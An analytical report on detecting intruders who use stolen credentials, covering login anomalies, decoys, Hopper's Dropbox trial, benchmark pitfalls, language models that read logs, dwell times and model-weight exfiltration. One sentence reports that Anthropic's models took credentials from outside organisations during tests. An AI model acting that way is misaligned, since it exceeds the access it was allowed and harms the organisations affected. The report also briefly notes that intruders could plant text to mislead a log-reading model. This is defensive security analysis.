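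Detection software can flag logins from an unusual place or device by comparing them with a history of the networks and machines the account's owner uses. A login from London an hour after one from Singapore suggests that two people are using the account. Staff who travel or get a new laptop trigger the same alert. Attackers can also hide their location. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider consistently uses proxy networks, which pass its traffic through other computers, and keeps changing the names of its machines. Malware that works from the victim's own laptop avoids both signs because it uses the expected device and location.

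Scattered Spider registers a new second factor on accounts it takes over, and this is a good event to watch because employees rarely do it. If a company has 3,000 employees and each registers a new device every two years, the company will see about four registrations a day, few enough for someone to confirm each one with the employee. The confirmation has to go through a channel the intruder doesn't control. A thief with a copied session token may never register anything, so this check would miss them.

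A chain of logins that switches from one person's account to another's can reveal an intruder. The intruder might go from an engineer's laptop to a shared server, find an administrator's credentials there, and use them to open the server that manages everyone's permissions. Each login may look normal, but the chain starts with the engineer's account and ends with the administrator's. To detect the switch, a company needs login records from all the machines involved and an accurate list of who owns which laptop. The method fails if the first victim already has all the access the intruder wants, because the intruder then has no reason to switch accounts.

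**Unusual volumes.** *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, advises companies to flag abnormal bulk requests and suspicious use of the tokens that connected apps hold (Kutscher, 2026). Such alarms might have caught the Salesloft Drift thieves, who exported whole customer databases through an approved connection. The alarms require a record of what each account normally reads, and an intruder can avoid them by stealing slowly. If an alarm goes off at three times an employee's usual daily volume, an intruder who reads only as much as she does each day could continue for 60 days without triggering it.

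A company can also look more closely when theft is more likely, such as when someone leaves. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests reviewing the recent activity of departing people who have access to the most sensitive data, and reports that this check has caught many breaches. It works because few people leave in any week. It doesn't help against an outsider who steals the login of someone who isn't leaving.

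Decoy credentials avoid most false alarms. The security team creates a key or account that has no legitimate use and leaves it where an intruder would look, such as in a settings file or an old document about logins. Any attempt to use it therefore justifies an investigation, however many ordinary logins the company has. An intruder who finds ten keys, two of them decoys, and tries three at random has about a 53% chance of trying a decoy.

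Decoys such as fake keys must look real to expose intruders, and few people can know which items are decoys. An intruder who already has all the access they need will not touch one, and someone who reads the security team's notes can avoid them. Curious employees and the company's own scanners, which may test any key they find, can cause false alarms.

In November 2023, an intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and code systems with credentials exposed in that autumn's breach at Okta. Cloudflare had not replaced these few credentials because it wrongly thought they were not in use. Disabling a credential believed to be idle would be better, but an alarm on its first use could expose whoever had it almost as well as a decoy credential would.

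### Hopper's trial at Dropbox

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough public test of the identity-switching method, used 15 months of login records from the corporate network of Dropbox, a file-storage company. The records covered about 784 million logins between 2,327 machines.

Hopper is a program that represents each machine as a point and each login as an arrow between two points. When someone logs in from a server to another machine, Hopper searches the previous 24 hours for logins to that server that could have led to this one. It uses them to reconstruct the whole path and identify who probably started it. It then checks whether the path switches to someone else's credentials and whether it reaches a machine that the person could not access with their own.

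Hopper raises an alarm if the records clearly show both, but often they don't. For example, if an engineer and an administrator both logged in to a server that morning, either could have made a later login from it with the administrator's credentials. In these cases Hopper scores how rare the path is compared with those of the past 30 days, and raises alarms only for the most suspicious. The security team sets a rough daily budget for these alarms, which was five in the main test.

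Dropbox knew of no real intruder who had moved through its network, so Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated attacks to the records. The data also contained one attack by Dropbox's red team, staff who test its defences by trying to break in. For comparison, the researchers ran SAL, an earlier program that flags rare types of login.

| Program | Attacks caught, out of 327 | False alarms in 13 months |
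|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 (94.5%) | 3,560 |
| SAL, set to raise about as many false alarms | 156 (47.7%) | 3,556 |
| SAL, set to catch as many attacks | 309 (94.5%) | 27,927 |

Hopper raised about nine false alarms a day, few enough for one analyst to check, even though it wrongly flagged 0.12% of the logins it examined, slightly worse than the 0.1% in the example above. The number was small because Hopper examined only about 7,400 of the roughly 1.8 million logins Dropbox recorded each day. The researchers had first removed printing jobs, contacts with update servers and about 30 kinds of routine automated login. At the same error rate, the full records would have produced about 2,200 false alarms a day.

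Among the remaining false alarms from clear switches of identity, 41.5% came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners. A company could have the program ignore that activity, but an intruder who imitated it would then be harder to catch.

Hopper missed 18 attacks. In nine cases the records gave the wrong type or owner for a machine, and Hopper caught all nine once the researchers corrected the records. In the other nine, the simulated attacker used only routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. Hopper would have caught these too if it had been allowed 11 alarms a day instead of five.

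The 94.5% is probably higher than a company would achieve against real attackers, because the researchers wrote both the program and the simulations. Their simulated attackers behaved in ways Hopper is designed to detect, collecting the credentials of people who had recently used each machine and moving until they reached a goal such as a server the first victim couldn't open. A real intruder might not switch credentials, or might exploit a software flaw that leaves no login record.

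The red team's attack is better evidence, because the researchers did not look at it until they had finished designing Hopper. The team started from a volunteer's laptop, obtained an administrator's credentials and reached a server that controls accounts. Hopper ranked this as the most suspicious path of the day. But this was only one attack, and a program that caught only half of all intruders would have had an even chance of catching it.

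### One dataset used many times

Few researchers can get a company's login records. Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models*, note that clean datasets are rare because logs are sensitive. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on one public dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the dataset covers 58 days, 12,425 users and about 1.65 billion events, including red-team attacks.

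How researchers prepare these data can affect results as much as the quality of their detector. All the attacks in the LANL records used NTLM, one of several Windows login protocols. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) reports that an earlier evaluation kept only NTLM logins from the first 14 days. This made detection easier by removing many harmless logins while keeping attacks.

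Deleting harmless logins from a dataset before testing a detector can greatly increase the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose a dataset has 100 malicious logins among a million harmless ones, and a detector flags 90% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real. If the researchers first delete 900,000 of the harmless logins, the same detector raises 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 47% are real.

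*On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) finds no justification for such filtering, because intruders can use other protocols too. It also objects to leaving out computer accounts and built-in accounts, which an intruder can use to run commands on other machines. It recommends training a detector on the first 41 hours of data and testing it on the rest. Including the weeks after the red team stopped on day 30 gives a better estimate of false alarms.

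Part of this criticism could also apply to Hopper, because the researchers removed automated logins. Dropbox's security team reviewed those logins first, and most belonged to accounts with very limited powers. But Hopper would have missed an intruder who took over one of those accounts and kept to its usual route.

Other researchers generate artificial records, as *LMDG* (2025) does for lateral movement. They can produce as many labelled attacks as they want, but the attacks depend on what the researchers imagine an intruder would do, and the harmless logins may be tidier than a real company's.

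### Language models that read logs

The survey *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes systems in which a language model reads log entries as text and picks out abnormal ones. This might help when different programs word the same event differently. *RedChronos* (2025) applies the idea to insider threats, which, like stolen logins, are hard to detect because the account is valid.

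Chagna and Goldschmidt trained a 3-billion-parameter model to interpret logs, then used it to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to check sessions as they happen. The smaller model took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per session and cost less than $50 a day to run. If it handles one session at a time, a company with a million sessions a day would need four to six copies, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

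The model's speed and cost do not show that it raises few enough false alarms. Chagna and Goldschmidt warn that standard measures such as accuracy are misleading in security. If one login in 30 million is an intruder's, a program that never raises an alarm is more than 99.99999% accurate. They also built balanced datasets for their work. If that means attacks are common in the test data, a good score is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a company where attacks are extremely rare.

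Language models may be more useful for checking alarms than for raising them. For example, a model could look up whether an employee is travelling or whether an administrator had a request to set up a laptop. If it correctly dismissed 99% of 1,000 false alarms a day, people would have to check only ten of them. It would also dismiss some real intruders, and an intruder who can write file names or job descriptions could try to mislead a model that reads them. SENTINEL-RL, which studies language-model agents in security teams, has another part of the system handle the reasoning about which machines connect to which. It argues that nobody can decide which machine to isolate without a map of those connections.

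Security teams also need an AI model that will help investigate intrusions. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in Bloomberg that Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 intrusion with an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after it could not rely on an American one.

### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The IT workers closely match the problem of intruders with valid credentials, since their employers give them the logins.

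Both figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out any that nobody has discovered. The shorter one also depends on attackers who want their victims to know, since the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of all cases and 44% of those involving ransomware. A state-backed thief would keep quiet, so 122 days is probably the better guide to how long one would go undetected.

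At one megabyte per second, a thief could send out more than 10 terabytes in 122 days, about five times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example.

Companies found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. In another 34%, someone outside told them, as customers told CircleCI and Okta. A developer whose model weights are stolen may not get such a warning, because no customer will notice anything unusual. Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic's models took credentials from outside organisations during tests as early as April 2026, and that Anthropic discovered this only when it audited its tests in late July.

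Late discovery also makes it harder to learn what happened. Mandiant considers the usual 90 days of log storage insufficient. Espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, so with 90-day storage, the logs showing how at least half of them began would have been gone by the time they were discovered. Intrusions using the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware went undetected for an average of 393 days. The attackers who stay longest often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware. Some also delete logs, so Mandiant recommends sending copies to a central store immediately.

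Some criminals steal data quickly. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers went from first access to copying out data in 72 minutes. An analyst who checks the night's alarms in the morning would be too late to stop them. These cases are extremes, and Palo Alto Networks sells products for responding quickly.

### How often a stolen login is the way in

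The published shares range from 9% to nearly 90%, mostly because each source counts something different. The 9% figure appears in Fixed Intel's repost of a SecurityWeek article on Mandiant's report. SecurityWeek also gives Mandiant's figure for intrusions into cloud services.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all intrusions | Stolen credentials as the first way in | 9% |
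| Mandiant, cloud intrusions | Stolen credentials as the first way in | 16% |
| Verizon | Credential abuse as the first way in | 13% |
| Verizon | Credential abuse at any point in the breach | 39% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Identity weaknesses that played a material role | Nearly 90% |

Mandiant counts phishing separately, although phishers often want a login. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, voice phishing was the way in for 11% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify one, and email phishing for 6%. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, but were behind only 6% of the cloud intrusions. An AI developer whose office applications and research machines run on cloud services should probably give more weight to the cloud figures.

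Verizon also began counting pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate way in. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% of first entries in a year, but would have been 16% without that change. The figures come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms, and cover more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon warns that its sample is biased. It now collects data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, so a campaign that exploits one software flaw at hundreds of companies could push up the share for flaws.

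The 39% is the most useful of these numbers for an AI developer because it includes intruders who broke in through a flaw and then used credentials they found inside, as the attacker at Hugging Face did. A detector that watches logins could catch them too. Palo Alto Networks' figure is too broad to compare, since an "identity weakness" could be an account with more permissions than it needed.

### When the intruder watches the defenders

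An intruder may be able to follow the investigation that an alarm sets off. The FBI and CISA write that Scattered Spider often searches a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion and the response. Its members frequently join the calls where staff plan how to remove them. To do this, they sometimes create new accounts inside the company, backed by fake social media profiles.

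An intruder with valid credentials may be able to read the company chat, so a security team that discusses an alarm there may warn them. The intruder can then switch to another machine, delete records or copy what they came for before losing access. The team can use a separate system for its discussions and check each participant's identity by some means other than a company login. This delays the response unless the team has set it up beforehand.

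Intruders' habit of searching a company's chat for news of an investigation can expose them. Few employees outside the security team have reason to run such a search, so it is worth an alarm. A false message about an investigation could also work as a decoy, though an intruder who had read the plans for it would know to avoid it.

### Research clusters and weight files

Hopper did well at Dropbox partly because people there used the network in regular ways. Most employees logged in directly from their laptops to the service they wanted, and more than 90% of machines received logins from at most ten others. Dropbox also limited each employee's access. The trial covered only its corporate network, since customers' data sat on separate systems.

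A research cluster probably lacks these features. Ho and colleagues warn that the number of possible paths can become very large when many people log in to shared servers and connect from them to other machines. If 50 researchers have used a shared server in the past day, a later login from it could belong to any of them. If the path runs through two such servers, there could be 2,500 possible paths. They add that where many users have powerful accounts, an intruder may not need to switch credentials and so may escape detection. Jobs that share a service account have a similar effect, because the records may show only the account, not the researcher whose login started the job.

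Research work is also irregular. A researcher may run one job on Monday and 400 on Tuesday, log in at 3 a.m. because a training run has crashed, and read several terabytes of data for a legitimate reason. Coding agents add thousands of commands under her name. A thief could read a whole model without triggering a volume alarm set high enough to tolerate this activity. None of the evaluations described here used records from a research cluster, so it is unknown how well any detector would work on one.

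A developer can learn more by watching for events that are rare even in a cluster, such as a new permission to read checkpoints or a service account appearing on a machine for the first time. Programs are more predictable than researchers, so an unexpected login by a service account is easier to explain or rule out.

Transfers of weight files out of protected storage are relatively easy to monitor. The developer knows which files matter, they are very large, and they have few legitimate destinations, such as the data centres that serve customers. If staff make 200 such transfers a month, software can match each one with an approved request. A transfer without a request is suspicious regardless of whose login started it, so the security team doesn't need to know how that person normally behaves. Matching reads inside the cluster with requests is impractical because every job that uses a model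 has to load its weights, which makes reads too common.

An intruder can try to hide a transfer by making it small and slow. Sending a 2-terabyte model over 122 days takes about 16 gigabytes a day, which should stand out on a machine that has no reason to send out much data. If the hundredfold compression projected by Brown and colleagues is possible, the daily amount falls to about 160 megabytes, which would be easy to miss in one researcher's ordinary traffic. Transfers are therefore easy to monitor only where few routes lead out of the storage and each carries little other traffic.
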